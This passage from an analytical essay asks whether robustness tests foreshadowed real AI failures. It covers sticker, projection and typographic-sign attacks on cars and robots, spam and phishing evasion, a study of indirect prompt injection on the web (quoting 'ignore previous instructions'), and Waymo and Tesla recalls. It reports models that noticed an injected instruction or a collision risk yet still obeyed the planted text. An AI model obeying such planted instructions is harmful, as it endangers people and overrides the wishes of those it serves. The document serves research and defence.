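Wang and colleagues also showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one video frame to the next, typically drops a lost object within three seconds. The systems in these three cars kept the sign until the car had passed its position, however long that took, which Wang and colleagues call *spatial memorisation*.

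To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to work at every moment when the camera might otherwise detect it, because one detection is enough for the system to store the sign. A fake sign has to register only once. If there are m such moments, h is the chance that hiding works at a given moment, a is the chance that faking works, and the moments are independent, then

P(sign stays hidden) = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

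P(fake sign appears) = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₘ).

Suppose there are ten moments in the drive. A hiding attack has to work at all of them, so one that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A faking attack has to work at least once, so one that works only 10% of the time at each moment succeeds overall with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

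In practice, the ten moments are not independent, because the light and the printed pattern hardly change between them. If the attack always worked at all ten moments or at none, the two probabilities would stay at 90% and 10%. Real cases probably fall between complete dependence and independence.

An attack's average success rate over frames can hide an important weakness, such as failure at close range. When Wang and colleagues built the RP2 attack using full knowledge of the target model, it hid a STOP sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, and the average across all distances was 57%. After allowing for spatial memorisation at ordinary driving speeds, they calculated a success rate of 6.6%.

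The same calculation reverses a ranking. The SIB paper proposed one attack that hides signs and another that fakes them. Frame by frame, with full knowledge of the model, the hiding attack worked 87% of the time, about three times as often as the faking attack. With memorisation, the calculated rates are 45% for hiding and 88% for faking. Some technical improvements also lose their value. One design raised the frame-by-frame success of a faking attack by 22 percentage points, but its calculated success in a car rose only from 98.2% to 100%. (Wang and colleagues did not try fake signs on the four cars.)

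If this explanation is right, the slow driving in the car park made the attacks less likely to succeed. A car that can read a sign from 30 metres has about 13 seconds to read it at 5 mph, but little more than two seconds at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to memorise a sign, and an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign during each second, the attack would succeed on about 24% of the slow drives and 79% of the fast ones. The stickers might therefore work better on a real road than in the test.

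But memorisation can't be the whole explanation for the low success rate. The only car without it resisted every attack, and the car that missed its STOP sign had it. Wang and colleagues call memorisation one potential major factor. They don't establish why one manufacturer's STOP sign function was so much weaker than research models, but they suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned it to avoid false alarms or may still be using an older model.

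### Patterns that look ordinary

The study used real stickers in a real place, but their patterns came from an optimisation, like the pattern of Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker. It is a good test of whether computed attacks still work in a realistic setting, but it doesn't show whether natural content would have better predicted the cars' failures.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested attacks a little closer to natural content. Their method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or street art but detectors mistake for traffic signs. They drove two commercial vehicles past these pictures, ten times for each arrangement. A false 5 km/h limit or "Children Crossing" sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs.

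The gap between this 97% and the 6.67% for stickers doesn't show that ordinary-looking patterns are far more dangerous, because the pictures faked signs while the stickers hid them, and the two studies used different signs. Ma and colleagues' tests on eight research detectors allow a fairer comparison, since all the attacks tried to fake a STOP sign. On average, DiffSign succeeded 82.7% of the time and SIB's fake sign 17.0%. SIB reached 98.6% on the detector its designers had used to compute it, but mostly stayed below 5% on the others.

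DiffSign's pictures depend on a computed pattern, just as the stickers do, and their ordinary appearance was probably not what made them work. When Ma and colleagues left out the step that adjusts the pictures against a detector, their success rate with STOP signs fell from more than 80% to 0.9%. The researchers also asked 121 people whether each kind of picture was likely to appear in daily life. For DiffSign, 41% said yes, compared with 12% for SIB. An older method that left the word "STOP" in its pictures reached 63%, yet it fooled the detectors only 45.8% of the time.

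Ma and colleagues also tested the attacks in a driving simulator, where DiffSign made the car stop in all ten runs and the earlier attacks never did. They attribute this to the distance from which a detector can recognise each attack's picture. In an outdoor test, a detector recognised DiffSign's from as far as 30 metres but SIB's from only about 15, which would leave a moving car less time to react.

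This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' calculation that SIB's fake signs are very likely to succeed. They count a sign as successful once the system has memorised it, and they assume this takes at most a second. In the simulator, a sign counted as successful only if the car also stopped. A forecast for a real product therefore depends on software details that manufacturers seldom publish.

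### Projections, adverts and flashing lights

Other researchers have fooled products without computing a pattern. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, tested a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance device. They used plain images of people and signs, which they call phantoms because the images have no depth. When they projected a pedestrian onto a closed road, the Tesla braked from 18 to 14 mph. When a roadside screen played a video advertisement with a stop sign inserted for half a second, Tesla's autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. The Mobileye device gave false notifications about projected signs, and it did so again in *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021), in which a drone carried the projector. An earlier abstract of the phantom study, posted on the news page of IACR (2020), an association of cryptologists, adds that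 phantoms could make a car steer into the lane of oncoming traffic.

These attacks work for a different reason from the stickers. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), which includes an attack with projected lane markings, describes such images as exploiting what the model is meant to do rather than a weakness in it. A detector trained to find stop signs will find a clear picture of one. The attacker doesn't need the hidden model to share the quirks of a public one, which is good reason to expect the same type of failure in many camera-based products. The half-second advertisement also fits the idea that a fake sign has to register only briefly.

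The evidence is still thin. It covers only two products from 2020, and manufacturers may have changed their software since then. The researchers were demonstrating what could happen, so their results give no failure rate for ordinary roads. A projected pedestrian also looks natural, but it appears only if somebody sets up a projector.

Printed adverts come closer to a failure that needs no attacker. *bAdvertisement* (2022) mainly concerns traffic signs that an attacker hides in a printed advert, but it also shows a research detector labelling the people on a billboard as pedestrians. Adverts with people in them are common. To forecast how a particular car would respond, a tester could drive it past a random sample of billboards and count how often it brakes.

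A very simple disturbance can make a commercial system miss a sign. In *The Translucent Patch* (2020), the experimenters covered the front camera of a Tesla Model X with plain coloured film, and the car failed to detect a stop sign. This attack required access to the car. Wang and colleagues also cite an attack that casts shadows on signs, but they tried only stickers. Commercial cars would be worth testing with shadows, because trees and lamp posts cast them on signs every day.

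Flashing lights are common on real roads too. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated whether emergency lights might have contributed to 16 crashes in which Teslas on autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They fitted emergency lights to ordinary cars, filmed them with the cameras of seven commercial products, including a Tesla Model 3, and ran four open-source detectors on the footage. One detector found the car with a confidence of 0.98 in a frame with the lights off, but 0.03 in a frame with them on.

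Three further results make the lights a likely cause. Confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the rate at which a sensor showed the lights flashing. The fluctuation was worse in the dark. It also depended on which lights were used. A blue set had little effect on one detector, but with a red and blue set, that detector's confidence fell below 0.4 in a fifth of the frames.

Feldman and colleagues ran footage from commercial products through detectors that did not come from those products. They had no access to Tesla's software and warn that their explanation may not match what happened in the crashes. As with the hidden signs, a system with memory might not be fooled. Because the light flashes, the detector still finds the parked car in some frames, and a system that remembered the car would not lose it in the next frame. The researchers added three standard object trackers to one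 of the detectors, and none made up for the lost detections, though a manufacturer's software could do better or worse.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, told Feldman and colleagues that it knew of driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present". This is some evidence that this type of failure occurs in products, though not that it has the same cause as in the laboratory. Tesla replied that its bug bounty programme did not cover adversarial modifications to the environment, but an ambulance with its lights on is not one.

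### Robots that read instructions

Newer systems use vision-language models to choose actions, so a written message can affect them directly. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this on a small robotic vehicle. They put a second vehicle in its path, so the right command was to stop, and placed a printed sign on or beside the obstacle. One sign read "PROCEED ONWARD". They photographed the scene from the robot's position in different light and counted how often the model gave the command to proceed.

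| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one case, GPT-4o's explanation included the risk that the vehicle could collide with something if it moved forward, but still gave the sign as a reason to proceed. InternVL sometimes gave the dangerous command even when there was no sign, so a tester who ignored the "no sign" column would blame the sign for all of InternVL's errors.

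Anyone could read these signs, but Burbano and colleagues used a search to choose their words, colours and other features. In a separate driving test with street photographs, a sign saying "Proceed" had no effect in one colour scheme but made the model drive on in another. The wording generally mattered more than the appearance. On the same driving task, well-chosen words in plain black and white fooled GPT-4o 66% of the time, and adjusting the appearance as well raised this to 84%. A message someone writes on cardboard might work considerably less often, so the rates in the table are poor estimates of how often an ordinary sign would mislead a robot.

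Readable signs can also overfit the images used to design them. When Burbano and colleagues designed a separate sign for each view of a drone's landing site, the signs worked in 84% of those views but only 48% of new ones. Signs designed to work across several views succeeded 73% of the time on the original images and 71% on new ones. The success rate on new images is clearly the better figure to use for a forecast.

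The researchers then let the drone fly in a simulator, where its movement changed the view. It always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but when a roof covered in debris had a sign reading "Safe to land", it landed on that roof in 92% of runs. The sign worked despite the changes of distance, angle and light that weaken many computed patterns, perhaps because the model only has to read it.

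*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested a vision-language model on edited versions of real street scenes, using the views from six cameras on a car. In one scene, the model misinterpreted an advertisement it should have ignored and gave the command to turn right. In another, it was told to drive forward and kept going despite a "Road Closed" sign. The second error doesn't require an attacker, because real roads have such signs. However, two edited scenes are too few to estimate how often either error would happen.

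Neither study tested a vehicle on sale to the public, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But designers of newer systems can't avoid the problem by making a robot ignore all text. Burbano and colleagues point out that self-driving cars already have trouble with flaggers who hold up signs, and a car that ignored text couldn't read those signs.

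## What do people who attack deployed AI systems use?

Researchers attack cars and robots to show what can go wrong. A spammer only wants an advert to stay online, so has no reason to look for a cleverer method once a crude one works. Records of real attacks can therefore be used to check whether researchers are testing the attacks a product will face.

Broad collections of AI security incidents are a poor source of evidence on what attackers use. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) combined earlier reports with new ones into a database of 32 incidents. Many happened because organisations had not followed good practice in security and privacy. Grosse and colleagues suggest that controlling who has access may help against direct attacks on the AI, but they found little research on best practice.

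A collection of 32 cases is too small to show precisely what share of attackers target the model itself. If half had done so, the 95% margin of error would be about 17 percentage points either way, even if the cases were a random sample. They are not, because they depend on what victims choose to report. *Mind the Gap*, by Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, compared nine collections as they stood in June 2025. Only the database of 32 cases used anonymous reports, while most of the others relied on public sources such as news stories and research papers.

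Public records can also mix real attacks with demonstrations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, mainly from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE. One of the paper's categories covers attacks that academics carried out without malice, sometimes against products in use. Counting these as real attacks would exaggerate how often criminals use research methods.

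### Pictures altered to pass moderation

A few researchers have collected actual attacks. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) looked for pornographic adverts that spammers had altered to get past automatic moderation. They downloaded 4,042,698 images in 2018 from Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, two Chinese social media platforms that ban explicit pictures.

Their program first looked for text or a QR code, because an advert needs contact details. It then located the people in the picture and checked those regions for explicit content, since a spammer who obscured everything would lose the audience. Finally, it ran the picture through detectors from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept it if at least one failed to flag it. This produced 4,353 images, about one in 930 of those downloaded. More than a third got past all four detectors.

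| Alteration | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 1,517 | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blur | 829 | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 160 | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 132 | 3.0% |
| Transparency | 46 | 1.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many images had several alterations, and 816 had at least three. These alterations most resemble the synthetic corruptions in robustness benchmarks. People can easily see them, including the noise, so they are not pixel-level perturbations, and they are not unedited natural content either.

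A corruption test could have predicted some of these failures, but only with the right settings. Yuan and colleagues applied five of the alterations to 250 ordinary explicit pictures and ran the results through Google's and Yahoo's detectors. Rotating a picture by a right angle made little difference, but intermediate angles made the picture much harder to detect, so a tester who tried only right angles would have missed the weakness.

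Yuan and colleagues also searched their collection for high-quality images with almost imperceptible changes that got past all four detectors, and found none. To test the search program, they computed 200 such images that fooled Yahoo's detector. The program flagged 196, so it probably didn't miss computed attacks in the collection. But a change computed against one detector often fails on others. If a spammer had targeted only Baidu's detector and Google's had caught the picture, the search would have excluded it.

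The habits of a few spammers may also largely explain the shares in the table. One campaign accounted for 1,325 of the 4,353 images, and 1,238 of those were versions of the same picture. The pattern may be regional too. A smaller search of popular posts on Twitter found only six such adverts among 80,000 images. Yuan and colleagues suggest that stricter censorship gives spammers in China more reason to disguise their pictures.

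### Phishing pages that confused a detector

Phishing pages imitate a known company's website to steal passwords or other data. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes one security company's detector, which compares a page's appearance with the websites of well-known brands. If the page closely resembles a brand's site but isn't that site, the detector treats it as phishing. It lets through pages with little resemblance and puts those in between in a queue for human analysts.

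Most computed attacks depend on a gradient, which shows how to change each part of an input to push a model towards a chosen answer. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the public AI Incident Database and found no incident that involved gradients. They then studied about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that had left a commercial detector uncertain.

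The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked more closely at a small subset of the rest and found cheap tactics that attackers had known for decades. The companion site for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages, and two of the researchers described 11 current tactics in a talk announced in Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?*

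Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted. Some of the phishers may have evaded the detector by accident, for example by making a careless copy of a bank's login page. Such a failure would be a distribution shift rather than an attack on the model, even though a criminal caused it.

The sample could easily have missed the best computed attacks. It contains pages that left the detector uncertain, but a very successful attack would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would never reach the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues found no sign of gradients, but they say they cannot yet prove whether real attackers use them.

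Studies that depend on people noticing an attack have a different gap, because they miss the attacks that nobody notices. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, analysed messages that had passed every security filter at five companies over ten months. The sample included only emails that recipients had recognised and reported.

A phisher has to fool a person as well as the software, which limits how much a phishing page can differ from the page it imitates. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people phishing pages that had evaded a detector at its stricter threshold, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised other pages as phishing. Most of the hundreds of pages that the company supplied for the study were poorly made.

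Attackers may also avoid computed methods because they can learn little about the model inside a product. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook's spam detector has four layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries to learn how a model responds. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system also does not respond immediately, so a spammer may not know that a model was involved.

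Even contestants who were allowed to query a detector did not always use algorithms to evade it. In a 2021 competition, teams had to get phishing pages past a model they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. Of the top four teams, the third-placed team submitted a solution first and the winners submitted last, so an attacker who needed to work quickly might well prefer the third-placed team's method.

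### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars did not move until someone removed the cone. The protesters did not need to know anything about the AI models that drove the cars, and anyone passing could see what they had done.

The cone resembles a copy/paste attack because it is a familiar object in a place where it does not belong. A tester who wanted only scenes that arise by chance might have rejected a cone on a bonnet as implausible. For someone who wants to stop the car, how easy the scene is to arrange matters more than how likely it is to arise by chance. The taxis may not have misidentified anything, since stopping is a reasonable response to an unexplained object on the car. In that case, a test of the whole vehicle could have predicted the failure, but a test of image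 recognition alone would not have.

### Text written for AI agents

An AI agent that browses the web reads text from strangers, some of which contains instructions meant for the agent. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. They confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

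Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 instances. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them by apparent purpose, and some instances had more than one:

| Apparent purpose | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Exposing a visitor as an AI | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, site or person | 1,521 |
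| Obtaining secrets or hidden instructions | 13 |

Website operators had placed about four-fifths of the instances in the web archive on their own sites, often to keep automated visitors away or spoil the material those visitors collect. These operators are not attackers in the usual sense, but it is still a provoked failure if an agent obeys them.

54 templates accounted for 95% of the instances, and nearly all were instructions to abandon the model's task and do something else. Google also found little sophistication when it scanned monthly archives of two to three billion pages for *AI threats in the wild* (2026). Many instances were pranks or attempts to promote a business, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

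However, both searches started from known phrases, which partly explains why they found familiar, direct instructions. Both could have missed a subtler message that never tells the model to ignore anything. Neither search covered most social media, and a website can show its instructions only to AI agents while giving an archive's crawler a harmless page. The counts are therefore minimums, and the finding that the text is crude applies mainly to text that is easy to find.

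Most of the instructions did not work. Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of them to 13 models in four page formats and asked the models to summarise the page. Small models followed the instruction in 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. Closed commercial models followed it in 5 of 800 trials across all formats. In six cases, a model pointed out the malicious instruction but still obeyed it.

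These results roughly suggest that an agent reading pages at random would come across such instructions on about eight pages in a million. If it followed them as often as the closed models did, it would fail on about five pages in 100 million. But real agents do not read pages at random, and an attacker can put text where a particular agent is likely to find it. A summarising test also does not show what an agent would do if it could send emails or spend money.

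The text may also change. Khodayari and colleagues found year-old copies of some of the pages, and about two-thirds of those copies already contained an injection, so much of this material is old. Google reported that malicious instances rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands.

### Do attackers prefer cheap, recognisable content?

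The evidence that attackers use low-effort methods is fairly consistent across these very different systems, but the evidence that they prefer recognisable content is weaker. About 87% of the text instances were invisible to human visitors, for example because they were in a page's code or matched the background colour. Spam pictures and phishing pages stay recognisable because a customer or victim has to understand them. Website operators writing for a machine don't need people to understand the text, and hiding it takes almost no effort.

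Attackers may also appear to prefer crude methods because crude attacks are more likely to be noticed and recorded. Suppose investigators notice half of all crude attacks but only 1% of computed ones, and have recorded 100 crude attacks and no computed ones. There were probably about 200 crude attacks. But even if there had been 300 computed attacks, there would be a 5% chance that none were recorded, so investigators could not safely rule out that computed attacks were more common. Nobody has measured these detection rates for real attackers.

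*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on systems that detect network intrusions, notes that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients. It cites the study by Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim, so this is not a second, independent finding. It does give good reasons to expect such attacks to be rare in that field, since intruders normally cannot see a deployed model's gradients or query the system.

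Spam pictures offer better evidence of a real preference, because spammers upload image files and can set every pixel. They could have tried a computed change, yet Yuan and colleagues found only visible alterations. But this was in 2018, when crude methods already worked well, and that could change. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is c/p. Some invented prices show what could make spammers switch:

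| Situation | Crude alteration | Computed change |
|---|---|---|
| At first | $0.10 / 30% = $0.33 | $1.00 / 90% = $1.11 |
| After moderators improve their detector | $0.10 / 5% = $2.00 | $1.00 / 90% = $1.11 |
| After new software makes computing cheaper | $0.10 / 30% = $0.33 | $0.20 / 90% = $0.22 |

In the second row, the defence has blocked the easy attack and made a computed attack worthwhile. Defences can also make computed attacks harder. If Facebook's outer layers stopped blocking mass queries, attackers could learn more about the model and computed attacks would take less effort.

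The third row may be the more pressing concern. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of Sophos AI, who argued that the expensive part is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious signature, not calculating an adversarial change. AI agents can now do much of the work of software engineering, so they could reduce that cost. Google expects prompt injection to become more common and more sophisticated, partly because attackers have begun to automate their work with such agents.

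### What this means for pixel-level findings

Pixel-level attacks can already fool commercial products. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that pixel perturbations made commercial vision-language models misidentify a public figure as someone the attacker chose, and made image-editing services accept pictures that their safety filters were meant to refuse. Researchers staged these attacks, so they do not show that criminals use them, but products can be vulnerable even when no criminal use has been recorded.

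The risk depends partly on how an attacker reaches the model. Most of the stickers that researchers computed to fool commercial cars failed, but an uploaded file isn't degraded by printing or by a moving camera. A pixel-level weakness therefore deserves more attention in a moderation service than in a roadside camera. It also deserves more attention if one successful attack would do serious harm, or if attackers can download the model and calculate its gradients.

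Visible alterations predict the type of failure a moderation service will face next month better than pixel-level changes do. The operators might test rotated, speckled and partly covered pictures first, then repeat the pixel-level tests whenever they block one of those alterations. None of the field studies shows how many spammers would then switch to computed attacks.

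## Were unprovoked failures foreshadowed by tests?

A driverless taxi can pass a stopped school bus, and a chatbot can promise a discount that doesn't exist, without anyone trying to cause the failure. Some of these unprovoked failures are documented in recall notices, crash investigations or news reports, so they can be compared with test results published earlier. The comparison is easy to get wrong, because in hindsight a failure will usually resemble some earlier experiment.

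### When a finding counts as a forecast

It is fair to call an earlier finding a forecast if the researchers published it before the incident, named the object or condition that set off the failure (such as a flashing light or a coned-off lane), and tested a comparable system. For a car, a comparable system is one that does the same job with similar sensors.

These conditions guard against *hindsight bias*, people's tendency to see an event as more predictable once they know it happened. Someone who knows that a car crashed in a dust cloud may read an old paper on blurred images as a warning, even though it would not have led them to expect a crash in dust. To check for this bias, researchers could give judges an unlabeled mix of real and invented incidents and ask them to find earlier warnings of each. If the judges find as many for the invented incidents as for the real ones, their matches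 are weak evidence that tests foreshadowed the real failures.

Judges also have to count the warnings that never came true. Suppose that 1,200 conditions might plausibly confuse a car, and that 12 of them go on to cause incidents. Here are two invented histories:

| | Testers warned about 200 conditions | Testers warned about 1,000 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents with an earlier warning | 10 of 12 (83%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
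| Warnings that came true | 10 of 200 (5%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Other conditions that caused an incident | 2 of 1,000 (0.2%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |

A condition on the testers' list was 25 times as likely to cause an incident as one left off it when there were 200 warnings, but equally likely when there were 1,000. Anyone looking back from the incidents sees only the top row, which is the same in both histories. This is a practical problem because automated searches can produce so many warnings. Augustin and colleagues found more than 19,000 groups of misleading photographs, and a collection that large will match some incidents by chance.

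Under the rule, pixel-level findings can't count as forecasts of an unprovoked failure's type, because they don't identify a condition that arises in ordinary use. Incident records can't show whether these findings predict rankings either, because the records lack comparable failure rates for each product. Corruption tests have a better chance of passing because they identify conditions such as fog or blur.

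### Five groups of road incidents

Road incidents are among the better documented AI failures, because companies file recall notices with the regulator, NHTSA, and some notices explain what went wrong. The table compares five groups of incidents with the image and driving tests discussed so far. A search of the wider literature, or of the companies' private test records, might find closer matches.

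| Incident | Trigger | Earlier natural-content finding | Earlier pixel-level or corruption finding | Was it a forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo taxis pass stopped school buses, autumn 2025 | A stopped bus, after a change to the prediction software | No candidate | No candidate | No |
| Waymo taxis enter closed freeway lanes, spring 2026 | Ramp-closure signs and cones | A 2026 test in which a vision-language model drove on past a "Road Closed" sign | No candidate | No: different software, and the test may have come later |
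| Waymo taxis enter a closed freeway lane, November 2026 | An active construction closure | The same fleet's incidents that spring | No candidate | Yes, but the warning came from real use |
| Teslas crash in poor visibility | Glare, fog or dust | No candidate | Tests of image classifiers in simulated fog, from 2019 and 2020 | Partly: similar condition, different system |
| Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles | Possibly flashing lights | Feldman and colleagues' films of emergency lights, from 2025 | No candidate | No: the study set out to explain crashes that had already happened |

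Feldman and colleagues' study could still count as a forecast of later crashes. By the same rule, the projected pedestrian that made a Tesla brake in 2020 must count as an unfulfilled warning unless a similar image causes a problem on a real road.

### Buses that the cars had already noticed

Driving software has to recognise what is around the car, predict what other road users will do, and plan the car's own movements. Image tests examine only recognition, or *perception*, so they can't reveal *planning* errors, in which the software identifies the scene correctly but then does the wrong thing.

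In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled 3,067 vehicles. Some had slowed or stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August. Waymo designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. The release changed how the software predicts what others intend to do, so some cars that were yielding to a school bus calculated that they might be in its way and moved off.

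The cars had evidently detected the bus, since they yielded to it. A published photograph of a school bus that an image classifier mistook for a lorry would therefore have shown a different fault, even if it had looked like a warning of this one. A test of the whole vehicle could have found the real fault if testers had parked a bus with its stop arm out in front of a car and waited. The same test in July would have found nothing, because the behaviour appeared only with the August release.

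Another Waymo recall fits the same pattern. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. A test of whether the software can recognise floodwater would not have revealed the problem.

The best early forecast about the buses was based on one ordinary failure and a rough idea of how much Waymo's cars drove. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2025 after a single media report about a bus in Atlanta. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), investigators noted that the cars had passed 100 million miles in July and were adding about two million a week. They concluded that similar incidents had very likely happened already. They were right. Waymo later listed 12 traffic citations for this behaviour, the earliest dated 25 September.

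Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025. This too was a kind of forecast, that the cars would now stay stopped for school buses. But most of the incidents that investigators identified happened after that date, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy works. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that school officials had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

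The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and the period after the fix lasted almost a year. If there had been 12 incidents in the two months and 13 in the following twelve, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by about 82%. NHTSA has not published the figures needed to settle this.

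At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, NTSB, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. It then sent a prompt asking a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

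This failure is hard to classify as either a perception or a planning error. The prompt suggests that the software was unsure about the signals, which an image test might have detected, but a person gave the wrong answer. To predict the failure, a tester would have had to include the remote staff, and perhaps show them the same video under the same time pressure.

### Cones and closure signs

Waymo's freeway recall of June 2026 involves both kinds of error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that might drive at speed into construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributes the Bay Area incidents to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards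 "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone.

That "and/or" matters a lot when judging a test. If the cars failed to recognise the zone, photographs of unusual cone layouts might have exposed the weakness. If they recognised it but treated something else as more dangerous, only a driving test with two competing hazards would have exposed it. The notice doesn't separate the two cases, so even a published test with exactly the right cones would only provisionally count as foreshadowing the failures.

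These 13 incidents happened on three days, probably because cars with the same software came to the same closures and made the same mistake. All 13 matter for estimating the danger to a road crew, but they amount to closer to three independent cases for estimating how many closures the software mishandles.

By 29 June every affected vehicle had new software, which Waymo said would recognise construction zones better and give them more priority. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that California then barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries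 or collisions.

The recall notice meets all three conditions as a forecast of the 5 November incident. NHTSA had it by July, it named construction closures, and it concerned the same fleet, although with older software. It is a weaker forecast of the next day's incident, which involved neither cones nor closure signs. The car tried to steer around patrol vehicles, so it had presumably detected them, and the software may have misjudged what they were doing.

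### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's crashes in poor visibility are more clearly failures of perception. *Full Self-Driving*, or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and needs a driver to supervise it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes that investigators found by reviewing Tesla's responses, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

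Researchers had been testing image classifiers in simulated fog for years before these crashes became known, so corruption tests could reasonably be said to have anticipated the condition. But fog was only one of 38 corruptions in Taori and colleagues' set, and most drivers could have predicted that fog and low sun would cause problems for a camera. A test should count as a forecast only if it improves on such guesses, for example by finding the fog density at which a particular system stops detecting cars.

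The suspected defect also involves more than poor vision. NHTSA is investigating whether FSD fails to detect that its cameras have degraded and to warn the driver in time. A system that saw badly in fog but handed over control early might be safe enough, yet it could get the same accuracy score as one that saw equally badly and kept driving. To forecast these crashes, a test would have had to measure whether the software detected that it was seeing poorly, and how many seconds' warning the driver got.

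Tesla began work on an update to this warning system in June 2024. Tesla later concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had received it.

Tesla may have better internal forecasts. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for the background to a company document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to how Tesla understood the limits of relying on cameras alone. NHTSA also asks for test results and for the distances at which FSD can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. If Tesla recorded such distances before the crashes, they would match the failures much more closely than any classifier's score in simulated fog. Outsiders can't apply the rule to tests they haven't seen, so the table omits companies' private forecasts, whether right or wrong.

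### What went wrong with chatbots

Chatbots have no equivalent of a recall notice, so researchers depend on conversations that somebody made public. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and major news sites, and kept 68 conversations. Each had to involve a text chatbot, be backed by credible evidence showing at least a large part of the conversation, and be something that could harm the organisation running the chatbot.

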